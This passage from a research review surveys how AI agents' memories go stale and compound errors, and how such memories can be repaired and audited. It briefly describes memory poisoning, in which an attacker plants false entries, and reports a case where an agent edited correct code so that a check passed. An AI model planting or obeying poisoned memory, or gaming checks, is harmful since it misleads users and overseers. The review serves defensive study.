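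Chae and colleagues prove that this works for any sequence of corrections when each conclusion follows a fixed rule. The model must apply the rule correctly and record a certificate. The conclusion can't change as long as nothing in the certificate changes. Each new derivation must also use all the relevant evidence, including evidence without a recorded link. This last condition is hard to meet in practice. When a quarter of the required supports were missing from the search results, the model's links reached only 80 percent of the stale entries.

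A simpler method would record a link only if the conclusion would not hold without that piece of evidence, but this fails when several sources support the same conclusion. If either the log or the email were removed, A would still hold because of the other, so the method records no link to either. A then has no links and stays in memory even if both sources fail.

The same problem arises when a conclusion requires at least two of four facts and three are true, because losing any one of the three does not change the conclusion. In the experiment, 21 percent of conclusions had no single fact whose loss would change them, and links from the "but for" test reached only 83 to 85 percent of the stale entries.

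StateGraph's question to the model is also a "but for" test. It keeps a weak link where the simple test would keep none, so it could mark A as uncertain if both sources failed. But it doesn't follow consequences past a weak link, so a lesson that depended only on A, such as "send imports slowly", could stay active.

The work that incomplete links can save depends on the amount of redundant evidence. Chae and colleagues also used public questions that require looking up a chain of facts, each needed to find the next, so a correction made nearly every dependent entry stale. Even in the supply-chain tests, identifying the links used about 100,000 tokens per history with one model and 12,500 with a more economical setup, but saved only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of repair work. Any net saving would have to come from long-lived memories in which deriving a conclusion again takes a lot of work.

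### Withdrawing without deleting

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) presents P-Mem, a system that can undo a mistaken update. For each key (a named attribute, such as a client's budget), P-Mem keeps one current value and also stores the values it replaced, with their sources.

Suppose an agent's memory records a budget of $30,000 and then replaces it with $50,000. A week later, the user says that $50,000 was an error but doesn't repeat the old figure. If the memory overwrote $30,000, that figure is lost. A plain list may still contain it, but nothing identifies it as the value that $50,000 replaced. P-Mem stores a link between the two values, so it can restore $30,000.

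P-Mem can also leave a conflict unresolved until new evidence settles it. If two messages give different meeting rooms and neither has priority, P-Mem marks the current value as contested and keeps the other as an alternative.

In 140 tests where a user retracted a mistaken update, P-Mem restored the earlier value every time, while a version that didn't keep displaced values never did. Graphiti kept the old value but never restored it, because it has no operation for reopening old values. A search over the raw text recovered 98 percent of the values when the retraction came immediately and 92 percent after 32 unrelated updates, so keeping the original record worked nearly as well in this test.

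P-Mem had a much larger advantage when the same fact changed repeatedly. After eight changes, it gave the current value every time, while the model that searched the raw text was right 25 percent of the time. The search found nearly all the relevant statements, but the model couldn't determine their order. Numbering the statements raised the model's score to 64 percent.

P-Mem did worse on ordinary conversations, where people mention changes in passing and describe the same attribute in different words. On 78 questions about updated facts, answers from its store of current values were correct 52.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for a search of the original messages. Using a larger model to extract facts raised the score to 61.5 percent, but that model filed 20,141 facts under 18,050 keys, so old and new values of the same attribute were often stored under different keys.

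A restored value may also have become stale. P-Mem links only the versions of a single fact, so if the agent had planned a project around a $50,000 budget, restoring the old budget would leave the plan unchanged. A full repair would also need links between different facts, like those in Tether.

Keeping old entries also lets an agent answer questions about the past. In the PACMI experiment, a system that rewrote entries in place answered only 42 percent of such questions correctly, while every other system scored at least 95 percent.

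It can even be better not to store the withdrawal. Tether determines which verdicts to withdraw each time the agent reads them. When Wang and colleagues had it write "unsettled" into the memory instead, the share of faulty objects published rose from 0.3 to 2.0 percent. The model that updated the memory in later sessions treated those changes as if someone had reported them and became worse at recording actual failures.

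TRACE takes a similar approach for an agent that rejoins a team after others have changed the shared plans. It can keep rejected entries in an audit store, where people can inspect them but the agent can't act on them. It readmits one of the agent's private notes only if the shared entry behind that note is still valid. In one set of tests by Xiong and colleagues, TRACE kept 93 to 98 percent of the valid information available and rejected more than 98 percent of the invalid information. Starting again with an empty memory rejected everything, including the valid information.

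### What a correct link doesn't prove

A link can accurately show where a false belief came from. For example, "API X failed" may be correctly linked to four timeouts, but the timeouts don't establish an outage. Similarly, TRACE requires a record of each entry's source before the agent can use the entry, but this doesn't guarantee that the source was right.

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) uses sources to restrict what an agent may say. Each entry stores its origin, when it was created and a pointer to the evidence. The agent may cite only entries that it opened while working on the current question, and it must support every claim with a cited entry or abstain. The system scored 95.6 percent on LongMemEval and 93.6 percent on LoCoMo, but these scores reflect its whole design, not this rule alone.

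Software can block citations to entries the agent never opened, but deciding whether an entry supports a claim still takes judgment, so Zhu and Wu's claim that the rule structurally excludes fabrication is too strong. For example, the agent could open the entry "API X failed", cite it accurately and repeat the original mistake. The rule makes such an answer easier to trace, and it would be more useful if the agent also had to check that the cited entry was still active.

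### Carrying failed checks forward

An agent may not be able to repair every affected entry at once. It might run out of time, or the evidence it needs might not be available yet. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, propose keeping each failed check as an obligation for the next revision. The entries to reconsider at time t are then

Sₜ = Desc*(Cₜ ∪ Dₜ₋₁) ∩ V

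Cₜ contains the sources that have just changed, and Dₜ₋₁ contains the checks that failed earlier. Desc* adds everything that depends on either, and V limits the result to entries that the agent may edit. Without Dₜ₋₁, an unrepaired entry would be selected again only if one of its sources changed.

Lin and colleagues tested this on six small workspaces, each with four linked projects and two changes to the sources. With GLM-5.3-Flash, all the entries ended up correct with or without the carried-forward checks, but the checks reduced revision calls from 39 to 36. With DeepSeek Flash, the checks raised the average share of incorrect entries from 5.6 to 8.3 percent.

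DeepSeek had changed some entries to match an upstream mistake. Suppose API X allows 100 requests per minute, but the memory says 200. The agent's import script correctly sends 100. A check reports that the script doesn't match the recorded limit, so the agent changes the script to 200. The check now passes, but both the recorded limit and the script are wrong.

To prevent this, Lin and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a change only if the new entry and everything it depends on pass their checks. Accepting all 130 revisions that DeepSeek proposed would have introduced new errors in 13 cases, while the rule introduced none. The rule improved the memory in 67 cases, compared with 48 when a whole revision was rejected if any part failed. GLM's revisions caused no new errors, so there the rule only delayed some correct changes.

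The environment used to test this rule supplied exact checks and a complete list of dependencies. An agent with ordinary notes would have neither, but it could still record the unfinished work. After the agent withdraws the log, an entry for the API X case could read: "Did a rate limit cause the timeouts on 3 March? The log we relied on belongs to another account. The provider's email still shows that a limit exists. We still need to get our own log and then recheck the explanation and anything that depends on it."

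## How do memory errors compound over time?

An agent's mistake can outlast the session that produced it in four ways. A wrong memory entry can persist because nothing removes it, and the agent can copy it into new entries. The entry can also steer the agent away from evidence that would correct it, or become the basis for a general rule. Experiments support all four, although the evidence for steering is mostly individual cases. But errors don't always accumulate. In one experiment, most of an error's influence faded within 12 turns of conversation, and agents that saved only checked work improved over about two thousand tasks.

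Suppose the entry "API X failed" is wrong because the provider was only limiting the agent's requests.

| Mechanism | What happens in later sessions |
|---|---|
| Persistence | The entry is still in memory months later |
| Copying | The agent writes "import postponed because API X is down" |
| Steering | The agent uses a slower backup service, so it never sees API X work |
| Generalization | The agent writes "don't use outside services for bulk imports" |

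Deleting "API X failed" leaves the note about the import and the rule about outside services in place. Rewriting the notes may not help either, because the model can carry a false claim into the new version. *KEEPER* (2026) calls this self-consistency bias.

### NELL

Errors compounded in programs that learned from their own conclusions long before agents kept notes. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, began reading the web at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010, and its designers intended it to run forever. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge et al., 2010) describes its first 67 days.

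NELL started with 123 categories, such as cities and scientists, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, with 10 to 15 examples of each. In each cycle, it used its existing beliefs to learn signs of a category, such as the phrase "mayor of X" for cities. It then used those signs to find new members, which helped it learn more signs.

NELL added 242,453 beliefs in 66 cycles. Human judges checked a random sample of 100 from each third of the run.

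| Cycles | Beliefs added | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

With samples of 100, each percentage could be off by up to ten points, but a fall from 90 to 57 percent is too large to be chance.

One of NELL's mistakes began with the correct belief that cookies are baked goods. Web pages also use the word for small files that browsers store, so NELL learned the phrase "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods. The phrase led it to "persistent cookies". A second component, which classified names by their form, assigned it to the same category because the name ended in "cookies", and NELL recorded persistent cookies as a baked good.

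Carlson and colleagues had built several safeguards against this kind of drift into NELL. It kept unconfirmed candidates separate from beliefs and recorded the evidence for each belief. It accepted a candidate only if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or several components proposed it. It also rejected candidates that broke known constraints, such as the rule that nothing is both a city and an athlete. A person approved the inference rules it learned.

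More than half of NELL's beliefs had support from several components, but this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because the components learned from the same stock of beliefs. The component that looked for phrases gave a candidate belief a probability of 1 − 0.5ⁿ when the candidate matched n phrases, so four matches were enough to pass 0.9. Like BeliefMem's noisy-OR rule, this formula would count the four phrases as separate evidence even if NELL had learned all of them from one mistaken belief.

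This version of NELL also never removed a belief it had accepted. The designers planned to have a person help for 10 to 15 minutes a day. Later versions could drop beliefs, and visitors to the project's website reported mistakes.

Part of the decline came from NELL finding the easiest facts first, not from compounding. Accuracy also varied by subject. All the sampled scientists from the last third of the run were correct, while accuracy for card games fell from 40 to 20 to 0 percent as NELL picked up strings of words from casino spam. In the last third it added 2,472 supposed card games, more than four times as many as in either earlier third. Average accuracy over a whole memory can therefore hide a subject on which the memory has become useless.

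### Copying past work

Agents built on language models can repeat mistakes more directly, because many of them retrieve earlier work as an example to follow. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents. One writes code to answer questions about medical records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

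This tendency helps the agent when the stored work is right and hurts it when the work is wrong. To compare the two effects, the researchers varied what the agents saved. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples and worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent saves | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
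| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that passes a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The medical and driving agents did clearly worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, even though saving everything gave them more than 2,000 records to draw on. Saving only the records a language model approved helped the medical agent a great deal, but the driving agent still did worse than with its original examples.

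These totals don't show how much of the damage came from copying, so Xiong and colleagues ran a second version of the driving agent. It retrieved the same stored tasks but saw the correct path for each one instead of the path the agent had planned. If the original agent did worse than this version, errors in the examples were hurting it. The original agent fell further behind as the run went on, both when it saved everything and when a language model approved its work. With the strict check, it started behind but overtook the version with correct paths after about 2,000 tasks.

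Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, which may be worse than current models at rejecting a bad example. The strict check also requires the correct answer, which a working agent rarely has. A coding agent can use its tests as a partial substitute, but it couldn't use them to check whether "API X failed" was the right explanation for four timeouts.

### Error reproduction

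An agent that derives rules from its past work can recreate an error that somebody has already deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. A stored rule affects what the agent does, the record of those actions goes into memory, and a later session derives a new rule from the record.

For example, suppose the coding agent wrongly concludes that API X fails on weekdays, so it runs its imports only on weekends. In a later session, the agent reads the log, sees that every successful import took place on a weekend, and writes the rule "run imports on weekends". Deleting the original conclusion changes neither the log nor the new rule.

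Wang and colleagues write the probability that this happens in one round as a product of three quantities:

P = q × α × η

The probability that a bad rule leads the system to store another bad rule is qαη, where q is the probability that the agent derives a rule from records of work the first rule influenced, α is the probability that the new rule is also bad, and η is the probability that the system stores it. If these were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the product would be 0.1. A system could lower this probability by leaving out the affected records, deriving rules more carefully, or checking each rule before storing it.

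The evidence for the full loop is limited. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the rule. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve both the old and the new rule mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both look harmful. They describe the result as an association and don't report how many rules were in each group.

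The researchers have better evidence that storing rules can lower performance. They tested agents on household, shopping and science tasks with three models. After ten rounds, agents that stored records of their past work completed 53.5 percent of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0 percent for agents that stored rules and 49.3 percent for agents that stored both. The researchers' system, Anti-Persistence, completed 59.9 percent. It keeps the records, derives guidance from them when a task calls for it, and discards the guidance afterwards. When the researchers changed it to store the guidance for later use, success fell by 3.3 to 28 points in all four settings they tested.

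A single wrong rule may do little harm. In another of their tests, an agent attempted 30 tasks under three conditions. It completed 23 percent with no rules, 40 percent with useful rules, and 20 percent with deliberately wrong rules, which is about one fewer task with the wrong rules than with none. But the rules were fixed and the agent attempted the tasks only once, so the errors could not compound.

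### How long one error lasts

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each, about topics such as a user's preferences, plans and routines. On the third turn, the assistant's answer contained one false statement, and the researchers followed its effects over the next 12 turns.

The false statement could affect later answers if the assistant saved it in memory or if the user asked a follow-up question that assumed it was true. To separate these effects, Xiao and colleagues ran four versions of each conversation, with the error entering through memory, the next question, both, or neither. A larger language model played the user.

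With both routes open, the share of conversations in which the false statement appeared in ordinary replies was initially 58 percentage points higher than in the version without the error for one model, and 64 points higher for the other. By the twelfth turn, these differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in memory, and even after it had disappeared from ordinary replies, the models could still repeat it when asked directly. A user who noticed no more mistakes might therefore wrongly assume that the error was gone.

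Errors introduced through memory had more lasting effects than errors introduced through the next question. Errors gradually dropped out when the model rewrote its whole memory after each turn, but stayed when it stored each exchange as a separate entry. Rewriting can also drop true statements, so it isn't necessarily safer.

The researchers then tried three repairs, applying each once before the third turn after the error. They measured how much more often the model gave the false statement when asked directly than in the clean version.

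| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | |
| Restore the conversation | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Restore the memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Restore both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Restoring both worked best, but this amounts to returning to a copy of the conversation in which the error never happened. A real agent has no such copy and would have to find whatever the error had affected. The comparison between the first two repairs is more useful. It suggests that a user who discovers that API X works should make sure the agent corrects the entry, because mentioning the discovery in the conversation may not be enough.

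The experiment used two small models with seven billion parameters each, and included only conversations in which the error had entered memory. The assistants only answered questions. Errors might last longer in an agent that also takes actions, because acting on a false belief can create new records that appear to support it.

### Errors that prevent their own correction

Some false beliefs are much easier to discover than others. If the coding agent wrongly believes that API X works, its next request will expose the mistake. If it wrongly believes that API X is down, it will tend to avoid the API and so miss the evidence that it works. Liao and colleagues tried to address this kind of self-reinforcing error by keeping rival explanations in BeliefMem. An agent with a 1 in 20 chance of retrying the API in each session would keep the false belief for 20 sessions on average. Over time, an agent's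 memory is therefore likely to collect more false reasons to avoid things than to try them.

*CALIMEM* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports one such case, in an agent that selects training data for other models. In each of 15 rounds, the agent chooses half the available examples, trains a model on them, and sees the score. In one task, the model had to identify cell types, and the agent was already filtering examples by confidence. It then also tried rebalancing, which changes each cell type's share of the data. The score fell from 0.860 to 0.853, and the agent recorded that rebalancing doesn't help and gave up on it.

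The result showed only that rebalancing had failed with that filter. Even this is uncertain, because each score came from a single training run and a difference of 0.007 could be noise. An agent that kept no general conclusions might have tried rebalancing again later.

Li and colleagues propose CaliMem, a system that requires the agent to predict the score before each trial and note what result would challenge its reasoning. In their example, the agent expects rebalancing to raise the score by 0.01, so the loss surprises it. It looks for an explanation and attributes the loss to the filter. It then records a narrower conclusion that leaves rebalancing as an option. They adapted this example from another run, so it illustrates the method but doesn't prove that the prediction made the difference.

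Their ablation, which tested Claude Opus 4.8 on two groups of biology tasks, provides better evidence. Adding memory without predictions raised scores by 0.44 and 1.71 points out of 100, while adding predictions without memory changed them by −0.09 and +0.54. Using both raised scores by 0.54 and 1.65 points over memory alone. Memory therefore helped even when some of its conclusions were too broad, and predictions helped most when the agent could use them to correct those conclusions.

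The coding agent could do something similar with little extra work. When it writes "API X failed", it could add "I expect a single request tomorrow to fail too". If that request succeeds, the agent has a specific reason to narrow the entry to bulk imports.

### Lessons that become too general

An agent that keeps rewriting its memory can make it worse, even when the experience behind it is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* using ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers the rule that turns one grid of colored squares into another. They started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model then wrote general lessons from these puzzles and their correct solutions, updating its notes after each one. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53 percent of the same puzzles when it used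 its notes.

When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved them all. Both memories came from the same correct solutions, so the damage must have come from the repeated rewriting. Early mistakes probably influenced later versions of the notes.

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The model grouped puzzles that didn't share an underlying rule, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew general lessons from examples that were too similar. The coding agent could make the second mistake when rewriting a note such as "on the basic plan, send imports slowly". If the rewrite drops "on the basic plan", the agent will keep slowing its imports after the team has upgraded.

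Stronger models also declined. The researchers let four models manage their own memory over 400 steps and tested them on 50 new puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Part of each drop may be chance, because the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate a model's real ability. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up well below what they scored without memory, which this effect can't explain. Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its memory after 400 steps, though less than earlier.

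### An illustrative model

A simple model shows why the balance between copying and correction matters. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let e be the share of entries that are wrong. In each cycle, the agent corrects a share c of the wrong entries. Meanwhile, each right entry becomes wrong with probability s + re. The term s stands for new mistakes, which happen whatever else is in memory. The term re stands for copied mistakes, which become more common as the share of wrong entries grows. The share in the next cycle is then

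e′ = (1 − c)e + (1 − e)(s + re)

The memory reaches a steady state when corrections balance new and copied mistakes:

ce = (1 − e)(s + re)

The table shows what happens with s = 0.01 and r = 0.3 if every entry is right at the start.

| Time | Wrong entries with c = 0.05 | Wrong entries with c = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 cycles | 8% | 4% |
| After 10 cycles | 27% | 7% |
| After 20 cycles | 75% | 10% |
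| Steady state | 84% | 11% |

While few entries are wrong, each wrong entry produces about 0.3 more per cycle. If the agent corrects only 5 percent of wrong entries per cycle, errors spread until few correct entries remain. If it corrects 35 percent, it removes errors faster than they spread, and the share of wrong entries stays above zero only because new mistakes arise independently of existing ones. The simplest models of an infection that people can catch repeatedly behave the same way.

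Making fewer new mistakes helps little when correction is slow. With c = 0.05, halving s to 0.005 still leaves about 84 percent of entries wrong in the steady state. Eliminating copying instead (r = 0) leaves about 17 percent wrong. An agent can therefore be careful about new observations and still end up with an unreliable memory if it keeps building on old entries without checking them.

The four mechanisms fit the model fairly well. Persistence means a low c, and r measures copying. Steering lowers c further, because the agent avoids the evidence it would need to correct the error. Generalization raises r, because a broad rule affects more tasks than a single fact does.

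After five cycles, the two memories differ by only four percentage points, so a short test might not reveal which will fail. The model is also much simpler than a real memory because it assumes a fixed number of entries, all equally likely to spread errors and equally easy to correct. NELL's card games and scientists show how wrong that assumption can be, and an agent's memory might cover several subjects, each with a very different balance between copying errors and correcting them.

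### What holds errors down

Checking entries before storing them reduces both new and copied mistakes. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) applies such a check to facts that a model extracts from conversations. With Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced invented material in memory by 31.8 and 26.6 percent on two sets of real conversations. The main drawback was that the check was more likely to reject facts that the source implied but didn't state.

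In Wang and colleagues' experiments, success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent when GPT-5.5 reviewed each new rule before the agent stored it. But when the researchers added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence, its success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. A rule can pass review and still be worse than guidance written for the task at hand.

Deleting records helps if the agent can judge which ones are harmful. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. With the strict check, this raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 percent on medical-record tasks and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, probably because the model's mistakes led it to remove useful records.

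They also combined this method with deleting records that the agent rarely used. The medical agent's memory shrank from 1,012 records to 248, and its accuracy was 42.9 percent, slightly higher than with the first method alone. Deleting rarely used records suits a store of interchangeable examples, but it would be risky for an assistant's notes about a user, where an entry about an allergy may go unused for a year and then become important.

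Keeping the original records can also limit the damage from memory errors. Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep a raw record, delete it or turn it into a lesson. The agents mostly kept the raw records. They were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn every record into a lesson, and as accurate as agents that could not write lessons.

Raw records can spread errors too, as they did when Xiong and colleagues' agents saved everything. The results may differ because those agents stored each task with their own output, while Wang and colleagues' agents also stored whether the attempt had succeeded. An agent needs that information to treat a failed attempt as a warning.

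Memory often helps despite its errors. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, an agent with no memory completed about 41 percent of tasks on average, eight percentage points less than the agent that stored only rules. Agents with larger memories did worse in some settings, but the overall results don't support giving up on memory.

It makes sense for an agent to check its most frequently used entries first, because errors spread when the agent retrieves them. Entries about what to avoid need a different trigger for checking, such as a set date for a low-effort retry, because the agent won't test them during ordinary work.

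### Deliberately false entries

Someone can also plant a false entry, an attack that security researchers call memory poisoning. Such an entry can persist, spread and turn into a rule like any other error, and Xiao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which contaminated memory affected an agent's answers, plans and behavior. But an attacker can choose a claim that the agent will use often and has little reason to check, so the average error rate is a poor measure of the risk. Agreement between entries offers little protection either, because several may come from the same attacker. An agent is safer if it records where each entry came from, doesn't treat outside text as established fact, and checks again before any action that could cause serious harm.

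## How could an agent's memory be audited?

An auditor can check whether a memory entry is true now, whether its recorded source supports it, and whether it affected a decision. Each check needs different records, and most agents keep few of them. In 2026, researchers built tools that trace a wrong answer back to the step that caused it, but in the main comparison the best tool found the exact step in only 46 percent of cases. Checking every entry is rarely practical, so the choice of which to check also matters. In one experiment, agents that made this choice themselves usually skipped the entry that mattered.

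### Three audit questions

For the entry "API X failed", the questions look like this:

| Question | Records needed | Check for API X |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true now? | What the entry covers, its date, and a way to test the present state | Send one request |
| Does its source support it? | A link to the exact passage, and the original text around it | Read the log and ask whether four timeouts establish a failure |
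| Did it affect a decision? | A log of what the agent retrieved and what it did next | Find out why the agent used a backup service on 10 March |

An entry can pass one check and fail another. For example, the entry "API X failed" may be false but harmless if the agent never acted on it.

Few memory systems keep all these records. According to the survey *Always-On Agents*, the records an accountable memory needs include sources, timestamps, confidence and a history of who changed what. Another survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), found that accountability comes mainly from tools outside the memory system and doesn't last beyond the session in which they computed it.

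### Does the source support the entry?

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 memory entries that language models had written from two sets of long conversations. The cited passages were not enough to support 42.5 percent of the entries from one set and 51 percent from the other. When Liu and Zhao searched the earlier conversation for up to 12 more passages, they found the missing support for about 60 percent of those entries, so most of the apparent failures were incomplete citations. Between 17 and 21 percent of all entries still lacked support.

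Some unsupported entries combined true facts into a claim that nobody had made. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social network. The entry stated that she was already building the academy with her network's support. Liu and Zhao therefore count an entry as supported only if every fact, relation and qualification in it is supported. For example, an auditor checking "an outage caused the timeouts on 3 March" has to confirm that the timeouts happened, that they happened on that date, and that an outage caused them.

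Three open-weight language models checked entries poorly, accepting between 59 and 90 percent of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method. A more detailed check could also make a model reject valid entries. When Liu and Zhao added four points to verify, all known to be true, Gemma-4-31B's acceptance of valid entries fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent, though Qwen3-30B's hardly changed. Stronger models may be more reliable, but an auditor should measure how often its checker is wrong before relying on it.

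### Did the entry affect a decision?

A log can show that an agent retrieved an entry and then acted in line with it, but the agent might have done the same thing without it. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) assesses separately whether the entry told the agent anything new, whether the agent acted on it, and whether that action changed the result. Suppose an entry recommends a delay between retries. The entry was redundant if the agent had already planned a delay after reading the code, but it counts as new if the agent had only displayed the code. When the record can't settle one of these points, the method leaves it undetermined.

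Rerunning the decision without the entry gives stronger evidence. But *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a study of robots, warns that a changed action is not enough to show that a robot used its memory. In its experiments, replacing a robot's memory with the history of the opposite task redirected the robot toward the wrong target. In a separate test, rebuilding a deleted memory recovered all 12 successes lost to the deletion. An auditor could compare the coding agent's choices when its memory contains "API X failed", "API X works", or neither.

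A single decision may not show a memory's whole effect. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) examines whether a memory changes an agent's action, whether the change persists as the agent sees more, and whether the agent recovers from a harmful change. A memory that makes an agent avoid API X for one request does much less harm than one that makes it avoid the API for months.

### Tracing a wrong answer with MemTrace

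An auditor can work backward from an agent's wrong answer. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded every operation in a memory system, along with its inputs and outputs. The records form a graph that connects an original message to the entries derived from it and, eventually, to the answer.

Suppose the provider's email gave API X's limit as 100 requests per minute, and the agent later gets the limit wrong. The fault could be in any of five places:

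| Type of error | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Extraction | The agent never stored the limit |
| Update | A later change replaced it with the wrong number |
| Deletion | A cleanup removed it |
| Retrieval | The entry was in memory, but the search missed it |
| Response | The search found it, but the model misused it |

MemTrace looks for the earliest decisive faulty operation. Everything upstream of that operation must have worked correctly, and correcting its output must be enough to fix the answer if every later step then works perfectly. If D is the set of operations that meet these conditions and t(o) is the time at which operation o ran, the target is

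o* = arg min t(o), for o in D

Deng and colleagues use the perfect later steps only as a definition and don't rerun the system. To find the operation, a language model starts from messages that seem relevant and follows the graph forward. A variant searches the operations by keyword instead.

They tested both on 160 real failures from four memory systems. Human annotators had identified the faulty operation in each one. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

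| Method | Correct error type | Correct operation | Tokens per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model the log in one piece | 51.9% | 18.8% | 1.17 million |
| Follow the graph | 54.4% | 38.1% | 1.88 million |
| Search the operations | 53.8% | 46.3% | 0.30 million |

The search was cheaper and found more of the faulty operations overall. Following the graph worked better on Mem0, where many errors began during extraction or updating, and found the faulty operation in 59.2 percent of cases. With the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, following the graph found the faulty operation in only 14.2 percent of cases across all four systems.

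These figures don't cover deletion, because none of the failures came from it. Only Mem0 supported deletion, and deletions made up about 1 percent of its changes to memory. MemTrace also uses the correct answer to choose where to start, and a working agent usually doesn't have that answer.

Even an unreliable diagnosis can help developers. Deng and colleagues used MemTrace to decide which prompts in Mem0 to rewrite, and Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1 to 66.7 percent. When they rewrote prompts without the diagnosis, the score fell to 44.7 percent.

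### What happens to a planted error?

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged their system's memory, which stored conversations that included images. In 133 cases, they changed a stored fact to a plausible wrong value, let the system process the rest of the conversation, and then asked a question that depended on the fact. As a control, they reordered the sentences of the same records without changing any facts.

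The system answered 45 percent of the questions incorrectly after the distortion and 2 percent after the control edit. At the end of the conversation, 80 percent of the distortions were still in memory. Ninety-seven percent of the wrong answers quoted the distorted record as evidence, so a check that each answer matched its citation would have passed most of them.

The control matters for any audit that reruns an agent. Jiang and colleagues counted 267 wrong answers across all the types of damage they planted in memory. Restoring the original fact corrected 209 of them, but another 55 were chance changes or also occurred under the control.

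Memory errors did much less harm when another record or image also held the fact. Distorting a fact raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else in memory held it, but by only 10 points when something else did. Removing a fact raised the rate by 59 points without another source and by 5 points with one. The other records give no protection if they are copies of the same mistake.

MemDoctor, Jiang and colleagues' system for repairing such errors, checks the steps in reverse. The model that built the memory lists the facts needed to answer a question and looks for them in the retrieved records, then in lower-ranked records, then in earlier versions. If it can't find a fact in any of these, it rewrites the record from the original conversation. It accepts a diagnosis only if it can locate the evidence.

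MemDoctor's repairs raised accuracy on one benchmark from 72.7 to 75.6 percent. They corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong. On a second benchmark, they raised accuracy from 51.8 to 55.4 percent. The model had only four billion parameters, so a stronger one might make better repairs.

Audits also work better when the auditor knows that an answer was wrong. In tests on 247 failures caused by planted errors, a larger model had up to five attempts and was told after each one whether its answer was still wrong. It identified the faulty stage in 67 percent of cases and recovered the right answer in 62 percent. Without that feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the distortion cases. An agent should therefore record users' complaints and failed actions next to the memory entries it relied on.

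### Choosing what to check

An agent can fail to check an important source even when it has a working link to it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave language models six one-line entries from an earlier agent and let them inspect the sources of two. One entry said that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and must not be used again. A newer record had withdrawn this prohibition, but the entry still stated it. Checking the entry's source would also have shown the newer record. The models then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, and the discount was the tempting option.

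In the main run, the models checked the prohibition in 20 percent of episodes, less than the 33 percent expected from picking two of six at random. When Nakayashiki removed the bad result and the prohibition from the entry's wording, the models checked the entry in 67 percent of episodes. Models may therefore be less likely to check a rule that reads as settled.

Later experiments compared several ways to choose the two checks. The first three rows of the table come from a memory with one prohibition. The other rows come from a memory with three prohibitions, one of which was outdated.

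| How the two checks were chosen | Decisions that followed the newest record | What went unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | 16% | The prohibition, in 85% of episodes |
| One of the agent's choices and a random other entry | 23% | Usually the prohibition |
| One of the agent's choices and the prohibition | 97% | Four other entries |
| The agent's own choice, with three prohibitions | 11% | Usually the outdated prohibition |
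| "Prefer the oldest entries" | 11% | Usually the outdated prohibition |
| "Prefer entries that state a limit on an option" | 100% | Nearly always the same valid prohibition |

Forcing the agent to check the outdated prohibition isn't practical, because somebody has to know in advance which entry is wrong. The rule about limits doesn't require that knowledge, but it succeeded in a memory where the outdated entry happened to limit the most tempting option. It would give no priority to a stale price or address, and it could have missed the third prohibition if that had been the outdated one.

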